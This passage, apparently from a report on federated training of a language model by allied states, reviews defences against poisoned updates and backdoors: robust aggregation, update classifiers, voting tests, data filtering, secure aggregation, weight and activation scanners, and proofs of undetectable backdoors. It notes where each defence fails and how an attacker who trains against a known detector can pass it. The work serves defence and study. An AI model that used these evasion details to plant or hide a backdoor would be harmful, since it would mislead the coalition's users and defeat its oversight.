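The server uses the update with the lowest score. In a coalition of five with one assumed attacker, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates. For the member that sends 0.08, the two nearest are 0.10 and 0.11, so its score is 0.02² + 0.03², or 0.0013. The table gives the scores for this round and a later one. Both rounds use a single weight to keep the arithmetic short.

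| Member | Update, round 1 | Krum score | Update, round 2 | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.0013 | 0.08 | 0.0013 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0010 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.0025 | 0.60 | 0.4705 |
| E (malicious) | −1.40 | 4.4404 | 0.12 | 0.0005 |

In round 1, Krum selects B's update, and the malicious member's score is more than a thousand times as high as anyone else's.

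### When an honest ally is the outlier

In round 2, the outlier is D, an honest member whose archive covers a region that the others rarely write about. Krum gives D's update by far the worst score and selects C's. D's value also has little effect on the median, which is 0.11 and would be the same whether D sent 0.15 or 15. The average is 0.20. Both rules therefore discard most of what the model could have learned from D's documents, even though the others may have invited D to join for that knowledge.

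Krum has another weakness in large models. Its score adds up differences over every weight, and the adapters in the *FedGraph* experiments had 16,777,216 weights. Most of the score comes from ordinary differences between honest members, so a harmful change along a few directions may hardly affect it.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tested rules of this kind on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Three of the ten members were attackers, who trained on answers that complied with harmful requests. With plain averaging, the share of the finished model's answers to such requests that passed a rule-based safety check fell from 91 per cent without attackers to 52 per cent with them. A version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates raised it only to 60 per cent. Trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values for each weight and averages the rest, left it at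 52 per cent.

Biswas and colleagues measured how often such comparisons reject honest members' updates. They adapted AlignIns, a published method that rejects updates whose direction or pattern of plus and minus signs differs from the others'. In their network of sixteen, it rejected 34 to 37 per cent of honest adapters and still missed between 3 and 25 per cent of the attacker's. It rejects so many honest adapters partly because it excludes anything more than one standard deviation from the median, and the value farthest from the median is always at least that far away. The method therefore rejects at least one update in almost every round, even if every member is honest.

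Better tuning can't remove the problem completely. Suppose four members send 0.10 and a fifth sends 0.60. The right result is 0.20, the average of all five, if the fifth is honest, and 0.10 if it is malicious. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise, 0.15, is wrong by 0.05 either way.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this ambiguity into a general limit. They write δ for the malicious share of the members and ζ² for the variance of the honest members' gradients around their average. For any training method, they prove, there are cases in which

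squared error ≥ a constant × δζ²

The error here is the length of the honest members' average gradient when training stops. It would be zero if the model fitted their data as well as it could. More rounds of training don't reduce the error below the limit. In the example with 0.60, the five updates have a standard deviation of 0.20 if all are honest, and the unavoidable error of 0.05 is a quarter of that.

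The proof assumes that the server knows nothing about the members except what they send. It also describes the worst case, so a real coalition may do better. If the members' data are alike, ζ is close to zero and the limit hardly matters, but allies who write in different languages about different regions could have a large ζ. The server needs other information to do better than the limit, such as examples of known attacks or a way to see how an update affects the model's behavior.

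### A classifier trained on known attacks

Safe-FedLLM uses examples. Before the joint training begins, Tao and colleagues simulate it with honest and malicious members and record their adapter updates. From these labelled records they train a simple classifier, which gives each new update a probability of being malicious:

*s* = σ(*a*·*x* + *c*)

The list *x* contains the changes in the *B* matrices of the model's first layer, scaled to a length of one so only their direction matters. The classifier learns the list *a* and the number *c*, and the function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier labels an update as malicious if its score is 0.8 or more.

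In the most successful version, each member trains a second, "shadow" adapter used only for checking. If the classifier flags a fraction *ρ* of the shadow adapter's training steps, the server multiplies that member's share of the average by (1 − *ρ*)⁷. With ten steps, a member keeps 48 per cent of its normal share after one flag and 8 per cent after three.

In one test, two of the ten members were malicious, the same share as one state in a coalition of five. With plain averaging, the proportion of safe answers fell from 91 to 61 per cent, while the shadow version of Safe-FedLLM kept it at 92 per cent. In a similar test with three malicious members, the check added five minutes to a run of about two and a half hours, and the shadow adapter doubled the memory needed.

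These are good results for an attack that the classifier was trained to recognise. The malicious members trained only on harmful answers, and the labelled examples appear to have come from the same collections of text. A coalition would not have labelled examples of the specific lie an ally might tell about a particular ship, and a single false fact would change the update much less than an archive of harmful answers. The shadow version also relies on every member to train its shadow adapter as instructed, and a malicious member might not.

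Tao and colleagues acknowledge three limits. Every member must start from the same random adapter as the classifier's training examples did, though a coalition could agree on this in advance. A classifier built for one base model may not work on another. The classifier's accuracy also falls as joint training changes the shared model, so the two versions without a shadow adapter stop updating each member's rating after 20 of the 100 rounds. They would therefore not detect an intruder who took over a member's server in round 30.

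### Why an adapter check must examine *BA*

The classifier also uses only part of each adapter. The model uses *W* + *BA*, so its behaviour depends on the product *BA*, which neither matrix determines alone. With single numbers in place of matrices, *B* = 2 and *A* = 3 give 6, and so do *B* = 6 and *A* = 1. A check based only on *B* would treat these as different, although they change the model identically. It would also fail to distinguish *B* = 2, *A* = 3 from *B* = 2, *A* = −3, which change the model in opposite directions.

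This is probably why Tao and colleagues need everyone to start from the same adapter. If all members begin with the same *A* and it changes little, their *B* matrices are roughly comparable. When Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns, they computed the products of *A* and *B* because different pairs of matrices can have the same effect.

Comparing products need not be expensive. The usual measure of how far two products point in the same direction is their dot product. For two adapters, this equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

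(*B₁*ᵀ*B₂*)(*A₂A₁*ᵀ)

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Both brackets contain only *r* × *r* numbers. For a rank of 16, each is a 16 × 16 table, so the server never has to write out the full product with its millions of entries.

### Looking for attackers who agree

Krum flags members whose updates differ from the rest. *FedGraph* instead flags members whose updates are too similar. It assumes that attackers planting the same backdoor push the weights in the same direction, while honest members with different data push them in various directions.

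The server first computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It links two members if their similarity exceeds 0.8. Each member then gets three numbers, which describe how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. A clustering program looks for a majority of members with similar numbers, and the server excludes everyone else. (The published formula compares the adapters' own numbers, not the products *BA*.)

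The best-known result comes from a test in which ten members, four of them malicious, trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The attackers poisoned half of their data so that a trigger made the model's tone hostile. Averaged over five kinds of trigger, the detection method caught 95.5 per cent of malicious updates and excluded 2.33 per cent of honest ones. FLAME, an older method that clusters the updates directly, caught between 8 and 31 per cent of malicious updates and excluded 40 to 61 per cent of honest ones.

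The 95.5 per cent figure depends on there being several attackers. The next table gives the results for different numbers of malicious members, averaged over the five triggers.

| Malicious members out of ten | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates excluded | Backdoor success under plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 85% | 7% | 16% |
| 3 | 65% | 6% | 38% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 2% | 68% |

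One trigger accounts for much of the dip at three attackers. With that trigger, the check caught only 17 per cent of the malicious updates, and the backdoor worked about as often as it did without a defence.

An example round from the paper helps explain why a lone attacker is so hard to catch. The four attackers were each linked to the other three, while the six honest members had no links and therefore zeros for all three numbers. A lone attacker in that round would also have had no links, so its numbers would have been identical to theirs. In another example, the honest members were all linked to one another, and a lone attacker would probably have stood out. The method can therefore find a single attacker when the honest members agree, which is least likely in a coalition whose members were chosen for their different knowledge.

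With one attacker, the check excluded about one honest member in every round and the attacker in about one round out of three. An excluded member was therefore about three times as likely to be honest as malicious, so a coalition that treated exclusion as evidence of guilt would usually accuse an honest one.

The paper argues that a lone attacker does little damage anyway. The attacker's backdoor worked 10 per cent of the time under plain averaging, and hardly ever with the check in place. But that attacker contributed only a tenth of the average. A single state in a coalition of five has as much influence as two attackers in ten, and it has no partner whose matching update would give it away.

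Uneven data also weakened the check when there were several attackers. In the most uneven setting, it caught 85 per cent of malicious updates and excluded 5 per cent of honest ones. For one trigger, it caught 56 per cent and excluded 15 per cent. The members' data differed only in text length, a milder difference than language or subject. Similar data might also cause problems in a coalition, since two honest allies with a common language and doctrine could produce updates similar enough to be mistaken for those of coordinated attackers.

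### Questioning the adapter and taking a vote

Biswas and colleagues developed a defence called CHORUS for networks without a server, such as the one in which refusals spread from member to member. Each receiver runs the adapter it has been sent and examines the answers, instead of comparing updates. Running the adapter automatically tests the effect of the product *BA*.

The first test builds on ICLScan, a method for inspecting finished models. The receiver writes a prompt with three example questions and answers. One of the questions contains a random word, and its answer is a refusal. The prompt ends with a new question that contains the same word. A clean adapter usually answers the new question, while one with a refusal backdoor tends to copy the refusal, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. Each receiver votes against an adapter that refuses more than 25 per cent of 30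 such prompts, and the majority decides.

The vote is useful because individual results are noisy, especially later in training. The attacker's average refusal rate on this test fell from 93 per cent in round 3 to 47 per cent in round 24. Biswas and colleagues think this is because an adapter that has thoroughly memorised its backdoor is less influenced by examples in the prompt.

The second test looks for the memorised sentence itself. Receivers collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing, then measure how much likelier each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. The example makes a big difference to a model that never learned the phrase, but hardly any to one that has memorised it. The receiver makes the same measurement on its own adapter and computes

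ratio = gain in the sender's adapter / gain in the receiver's adapter

A ratio below 0.1 leads to rejection. For one recovered refusal, the gain in log-probability per token was 1.07 in the receiver's adapter and −0.08 in the attacker's, so the ratio was −0.07. In the sixteen-member runs, attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and honest members' were at least 0.110.

On its own, the first test caught 90 per cent of the attacker's adapters and the second caught 92 per cent. Together they caught all of them in every round, with two models and two datasets, and rejected between 0.1 and 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. Training took three to four times as long. A participant who trains against the checks it knows about often passes them. In a trial by Biswas and colleagues, such an attacker eventually passed the first test but not the second.

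CHORUS assumes that honest members form a majority among every member's neighbours. In a coalition of five with one attacker, the assumption holds if all members exchange adapters directly, because each honest member has three honest neighbours and one malicious one. It fails in a ring, where each member has two neighbours, because those next to the attacker have only one honest neighbour. A lone attacker still couldn't win a vote there, since CHORUS accepts an adapter if the vote is tied.

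A second dishonest state would also break the assumption in the fully connected coalition. Three honest receivers and one accomplice would vote on each malicious adapter. If one honest receiver missed the backdoor, the vote would be tied at two to two and the adapter would pass the first test. The second test offers some protection because each receiver applies it independently.

Governments also might not vote on the technical evidence alone. A government that depends on an ally for its defence may hesitate to reject that ally's adapter. An intruder who finds a flaw in software that several members use could also take over more than one member's systems at once. In either case, there could be too few honest votes, even if only one state wanted to poison the model.

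The evidence covers only refusal backdoors. A false date for the Varley Bridge would be harder to find this way, because it involves no general behaviour, like refusing, that a receiver could trigger without knowing the subject. The second test might find other memorised sentences, but the false part of an answer may be a single number in an otherwise ordinary sentence. CHORUS could also misclassify an honest member whose records contain many refusals on grounds of secrecy, a case missing from the public training data.

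### Filtering the documents before training

In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), members check their own data for poisoned examples before joint training starts. Backdoor examples all teach the model the same unusual response, so they tend to produce similar gradients, which the method uses to find them.

Each member computes a gradient for every training example, using a *B* matrix in the last layer. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail, and clusters the results. It then sends the server only the centre of its largest cluster. The server clusters the centres it receives and sends back the centre of the main group. Each member then repeats its clustering with the returned centre included, keeps the examples that fall in the same cluster as that centre and discards the rest.

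The server's role is essential when some members hold mostly poisoned data. In one test, three fifths of the members had data that was 70 per cent poisoned, and these members were split between two backdoors. Members found 11 per cent of the poisoned examples when working alone and 99 per cent when using the common centre.

In the main tests, 25 members each had a tenth of their data poisoned. ProtegoFed found between 92 and 100 per cent of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero. When no data was poisoned, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Krum and the median had almost no effect against most of the attacks. On one set of questions, a backdoor worked 98 per cent of the time without a defence and 97 per cent with either rule, because both rules depend on a clean majority of members and there was none.

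But Zhao and colleagues assume the server and all members are honest. Their attacker is an outsider who gets bad examples into the data that members collect. In a coalition of five with one malicious state, the four honest members could clean their own archives, but nothing would make the fifth do so. ProtegoFed would be more useful against contamination of a public source that several allies use. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining it with a separate check on members' updates.

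It is also unclear whether the method can catch planted falsehoods. The poisoned examples in the tests all ended with the same misleading sentence, whereas documents that give a bridge the wrong opening year could be as varied as any others. The method may also discard clean examples that are merely unusual. In the tests with the most uneven distribution of poison, the reported scores for one dataset imply that about half of the examples it removed were clean. If those were an ally's only documents on a subject, the model would lose that ally's information about it.

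### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

Every check on members' updates requires someone to see each update separately, which members may have good reason to prevent. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, the server inferred likely words from members' private questions by examining their updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

In the standard method, from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), each pair of members agrees on a secret random number. One of the pair adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three members want to send 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05, and their pairs choose 7.31, 2.40 and 5.12:

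| Member | Update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | +7.31 − 2.40 | 4.93 |
| B | −0.01 | −7.31 + 5.12 | −2.20 |
| C | 0.05 | +2.40 − 5.12 | −2.67 |
| Sum | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

The random numbers cancel, so the sum is correct, but the server can't see what any one member sent. It therefore can't sort the updates, compute distances, classify them or run a single adapter on test questions. That rules out the median, Krum, Safe-FedLLM, *FedGraph* and the normalisation-layer check in *FedLNS*, at least in their ordinary forms. ProtegoFed fits better because members filter their own text, though each still has to reveal the centre of its main cluster.

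Several projects have tried to recover some of the lost protection. *RoFL* (2023), by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, requires each member to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within an agreed size limit. The server can verify the proof without seeing the update. Small harmful updates still get through, as with any size limit.

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) goes further by having members split each update into coded pieces and distribute them, so that the group can compute the distances between updates without reassembling any of them. The server learns those distances and uses them to apply a version of Krum. This version would therefore treat an honest ally with unusual data much as ordinary Krum does, and the distances reveal which members' data are alike.

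*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lets members verify that a hidden update passes any agreed check that can be written as a calculation. In principle, that could include a classifier like the one in Safe-FedLLM. The work required grows with the number of values in the update and the complexity of the check, so a simple test on a small adapter is far more practical than questioning a whole language model, as CHORUS does.

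The coalition could also run the checks in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading the data inside. The server could inspect each update there and release only the result. Members would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could be difficult if the manufacturer were based in one of the member states.

Secure aggregation also hides less in a small coalition than in a network of phones. If four of five members cooperate, they can securely add up their own updates and subtract the result from the total for all five, which leaves the fifth member's update. They could inspect a suspect's update this way, or an innocent ally's, without showing one another their individual updates.

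## Can a hidden trigger be found in the finished weights?

Testers can expose a backdoor by typing in its trigger, but they are unlikely to find it by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. At the same rate, sequences of two tokens would take 29 days and sequences of four about 200 million years.

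These figures cover only fixed strings. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, also describes attacks triggered by a topic, by a sentence structure, or by several separate words appearing together.

The figures can also overstate the difficulty of the search, because models often react to inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could set off the planted behaviour, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random pieces of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Trying every token in the vocabulary would have exposed that backdoor in minutes. Other models needed more of the trigger, so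 a coalition can't count on a single token being enough.

An attacker could also choose a common word as the trigger. In their study of dilution, Zhao and colleagues found that an everyday adverb worked on 94 to nearly 100 per cent of the questions that contained it, about as often as a made-up string. But ordinary test questions may well contain such a word, so the trigger is more likely to be discovered.

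A more efficient search, called trigger inversion, starts with a harmful output and adjusts the input step by step to make that output more probable. The tester needs some idea of what the backdoor does. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that gave entrants the harmful outputs. Recovering the planted triggers proved much harder than finding some input that produced those outputs. An input that makes a model misbehave is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

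A practical detector needs some other trace of the poisoning, one that it can find without guessing the trigger.

### Poisoned text that the model has memorised

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them when given almost no prompt. This is normally a privacy problem, but Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this memorisation to build a backdoor scanner. The scanner needs the complete weights, but not examples of the backdoor, knowledge of the trigger or any further training.

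The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's question. The model then generates a question and an answer, often close to something in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In a trial on twelve backdoored copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the output resembled the poisoned examples more closely than the clean examples.

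Next, the scanner finds strings of characters that recur across the outputs, much as biologists find recurring patterns in DNA. It cuts these into candidate triggers and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. It then computes

*L* = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × usual answer

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weightings. A low *L* suggests a trigger, for three reasons:

- Attention is a set of numbers that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of a question usually draw very little on a trigger, as if the model processed the two separately.
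- Entropy falls because a triggered model becomes unusually certain about what to write.
- The last term is the log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate. That answer becomes improbable once a trigger is present.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest *L* and tests them on other questions. If a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write software, it reports one if a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

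Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a hostile sentence and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still made the model write insecure code, which revealed the backdoor. When the scanner failed, it had either not isolated the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten.

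It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five.

The method works much better on some backdoors than on others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of detecting backdoors by comparing models, includes a test model whose trigger makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer. Such answers would still vary, and neither of the scanner's final tests would flag them. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but the final decision depends on choosing a suitable measure of it.

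A topic-like trigger may also leave little memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. The researchers had the model write 512 short passages without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that passage would not have activated it. The researchers didn't use Microsoft's full range of settings or its opening marker, so this isn't an exact test of the scanner, but it casts doubt on whether memorisation reliably reveals such triggers.

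Averaging could make the trigger even harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model directly on the poisoned text, whereas a coalition merges the poisoned copy with unpoisoned ones. The merged model might respond to the trigger without reproducing enough of the poisoned examples for the scanner to identify the trigger.

Scanning a coalition's model may also expose one member's confidential documents to another, because the scanner extracts memorised clean text along with the poisoned text. The members would have to agree on who runs the scan and what that person may see. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner of openly available models, for which this problem matters much less.

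### Readiness to copy a demonstrated refusal

A backdoored model seems to pick up a second trigger more easily than a clean model picks up a first. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to detect backdoors. The tester gives the model a prompt with examples in which a made-up trigger produces the suspected behaviour, then counts how often the model copies it. CHORUS, the voting defence for networks without a server, later borrowed this method for its first test.

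The method needs only the model's answers, so a member could use it on a shared model that runs on someone else's server. However, the tester must already suspect a particular behaviour, because the prompt has to demonstrate it.

Pang and colleagues report near-perfect detection across a range of models and attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results when they tried ICLScan on the models that repeat a hostile sentence:

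| Model | Backdoored copies | ICLScan detected | Microsoft's scanner detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 42% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 0% | 67% |

ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the examples in the prompt included the exact hostile sentence. The developers of a competing method made this comparison, so it may be biased.

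ICLScan appears to be more useful for detecting refusal backdoors. Biswas and colleagues tried six made-up triggers in CHORUS, and each separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. Every chatbot can already refuse, and refusals look much the same whatever the question, so one demonstration may work for many refusal backdoors. A coalition could reasonably run this test for refusals, but its members would learn little from a pass about other kinds of backdoor.

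### Patterns in an adapter's weights

It is also possible to look for a backdoor without running the model at all. An adapter's product *BA* can be written as a sum of simple rank-one matrices:

*BA* = *σ₁u₁v₁*ᵀ + *σ₂u₂v₂*ᵀ + … + *σᵣuᵣvᵣ*ᵀ

Here each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers with a length of one, and the singular values *σ*, in descending order, give the strength of each part. A backdoor often follows a simple rule, such as writing a certain word whenever the trigger appears, so one might expect a few strong parts to dominate the sum. A measure of this is

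concentration = *σ₁* / (*σ₁* + *σ₂* + … + *σᵣ*)

An adapter with singular values 4, 3 and 3 has a concentration of 0.4, while one with values 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five such statistics for each of four weight matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained a simple classifier on these numbers, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then labelled 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones without error.

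The test adapters closely resembled the training ones. Both sets used the same two types of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates, and every kind of clean data in the test also appeared in training. The researchers also assumed the attacker doesn't try to fool the detector. The result shows that a classifier can learn to recognise a known kind of backdoor in a known model, which is much easier than finding an unfamiliar backdoor.

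The useful statistic also varies between models. Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well a statistic separates two groups. It is the probability that the statistic ranks a random pair, one from each group, in the right order, so chance scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A statistic for how extreme the individual entries of *BA* are scored 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma. The overall size of the adapter was of little use, with scores between 0.57 and 0.61. Yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) separated its own clean and backdoored adapters perfectly using simple measures of size. The adapters were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that these classifiers partly detect how a particular research team trained its adapters.

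In a larger study, *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for models with up to 13 billion weights. They fed the adapter matrices directly to a neural network of a kind common in image recognition. When the training and test adapters contained the same type of backdoor, the network was right at least 98 per cent of the time. The table gives its accuracy on types that were not in its training data, where 50 per cent is no better than chance.

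| Trigger in the test adapters | Trained on fixed sentences | Trained on rare words | Trained on sentence structures | Trained on writing styles | Trained on the three other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 50% | 61% | 50% | 93% |
| Rare word | 54% | 100% | 57% | 50% | 90% |
| Sentence structure | 54% | 50% | 99% | 50% | 91% |
| Writing style | 64% | 50% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

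After training on one type of trigger, the classifier worked on only one of the twelve unfamiliar combinations. Training on three types, with a method designed to help it generalise, raised its accuracy on the fourth to between 90 and 95 per cent. A coalition using such a classifier should therefore train it on as many kinds of backdoor as possible.

Even 93 per cent accuracy is not very reassuring if the coalition checks many updates. If the classifier's error rate is the same for clean and backdoored adapters, it will flag 7 per cent of the clean ones. Four honest members each submitting one adapter per round would then produce about 28 false alarms over 100 rounds.

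Some of the failures may be fixable by moving the classifier's threshold. A classifier trained on fixed-sentence triggers was only 64 per cent accurate on writing-style triggers, but its AUROC was 0.97, so it scored nearly all backdoored adapters above clean ones and its threshold was in the wrong place. A coalition could correct the threshold if it had some adapters it knew to be clean, such as ones it had trained itself on public text.

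Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who copies the detector and adjusts a backdoored adapter until it passes. They conclude that these adjustments damage the adapter enough to put the attacker at a considerable disadvantage, but their figures only partly support this. In one test, every altered adapter passed and ordinary accuracy stayed at 97 per cent. The backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100 to 46 per cent, but a backdoor that works about half the time might still be useful to a government. This attacker had the detector's training data and settings, which a coalition could keep secret from outsiders but probably not from its own members.

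Neither study included an adapter that several parties had trained and averaged. Honest members' changes would add more parts to the sum and could hide the concentration that the smaller detector relies on.

### Internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A backdoor has to change these numbers somehow when the trigger appears, or the answer would stay the same. A linear probe turns them into a single score:

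score = *a*·*h* + *c*

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *a* is a list of the same length that the researcher has learned from examples, and *c* is a constant.

The idea became well known in 2024, when Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the researchers obtained *a* from generic pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger.

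A probe could run as an alarm while analysts use the model, but it can't find the trigger beforehand, because there is nothing unusual to detect until somebody enters it. The number of false alarms would matter a great deal. If analysts asked 10,000 questions a day, a probe that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise 100 false alarms a day, while the real trigger might appear once a year.

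Other experiments give mixed evidence on how general this trace is. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied triggers that make models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations down into a larger set of components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers had used triggers they already knew to choose those components. They also found that a component can reliably signal the trigger without causing the change of language.

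*Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests, and found that the activations for triggered requests came to resemble those for harmless ones. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore miss the ones the attacker had unlocked. The Anthropic probes worked on models whose backdoors involved an obvious change from helpful to hostile behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that these probes may not work on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to defeat a known probe.

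### Models the detectors were not built for

The most extensive test of backdoor detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, which NIST and others tested on models the teams had not been able to examine. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what happened as the models grew larger and more varied.

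Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had clean and backdoored examples to compare against. It performed considerably worse on large, complex models because the backdoor changed too small a part of the weights to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion required far more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew.

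Detection techniques that worked on image classifiers also often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work even when the basic idea stayed the same. In the adapter studies, detectors had similar trouble transferring between types of trigger. A coalition should therefore give little weight to a published detection rate unless the test involved a similar base model, training method and kind of backdoor.

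Reese and colleagues also found that models develop triggers nobody planted. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone who notices this can exploit it like a deliberate backdoor. A detector run on a language model might therefore find a phrase that reliably produces bad answers because of a quirk in the honest training data. The coalition would still want to fix the fault, but it couldn't conclude from the phrase alone that a member had cheated.

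The report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and says that their enormous range of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete. This may be too pessimistic about fixed triggers, because the scanner Microsoft announced twelve days after the report's date starts from text the model has memorised and so avoids searching the whole range. The assessment still seems right for triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, which the report also mentions.

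Another reason for caution is that the largest model in the detection studies above had 14 billion weights, while the American nuclear laboratories want to train one together with 70 billion.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better detectors will not remove every doubt. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable. Their two main results differ in what the inspector can see.

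In the first, the inspector has black-box access: it can submit inputs and observe outputs but can't read the weights. The attacker adds a component to a classifier that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer; otherwise it behaves exactly as before. To find an input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which nobody can do in a reasonable time if the signature scheme is secure. The construction works for any classifier.

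A signature-based backdoor isn't hidden from someone who can read the weights, because they contain the component that checks signatures. That person might recognise that something was wrong but still be unable to produce an input that activates the backdoor.

The second result covers white-box access, in which the inspector sees all the weights and even the training data. It applies to much simpler models, chiefly one known as random Fourier features. Such a model computes many values of the form

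cos(2π(*ω*·*x* + *b*))

where *x* is the input, and *ω* and *b* are random numbers that stay fixed. Training only determines how to add these values up. An honest developer draws each *ω* from the familiar bell-shaped distribution. The attacker draws it from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret direction. By adding a pattern along that direction to the input, the attacker shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since

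cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*

every value changes sign, and so does the model's decision.

To tell the two distributions apart, an inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can solve it, and they have linked it to problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This belief is well founded but unproven, and the theorem's guarantee of undetectability would no longer hold if somebody found a fast solution.

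Together, the results rule out an efficient detector that can always correctly tell whether any given model is free of backdoors, because such a detector would also break the cryptography. A supplier who offers a coalition that guarantee is therefore promising too much.

The theorem is much less relevant to the backdoors that a coalition is likely to encounter. The white-box result doesn't cover transformers, and it assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used to initialize the model, which an ordinary coalition member doesn't. A member that wanted to build a signature check into its update would have to fit it into the agreed architecture, and the check would have to survive several rounds of averaging with honest weights. Backdoors produced by training on poisoned text have no such cryptographic protection, and Microsoft's scanner can find many of them.

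The server's host, or whichever member supplies the starting model, is closer to the attacker in the theorem. If the coalition trains a model from scratch, the members could generate the initial random numbers jointly so that no single state chooses them. They would still need to confirm that the server had used those numbers.

### What a coalition has that a buyer lacks

Most of these methods assume a defender who has downloaded a finished model or adapter from a stranger. Biswas and colleagues observe that a coalition member is often worse off during joint training, since it may have neither labelled examples nor a clean model for comparison. Once training ends, though, a coalition that has kept good records is better off than that defender, because its records can include the base model, the shared model from each round and each member's updates.

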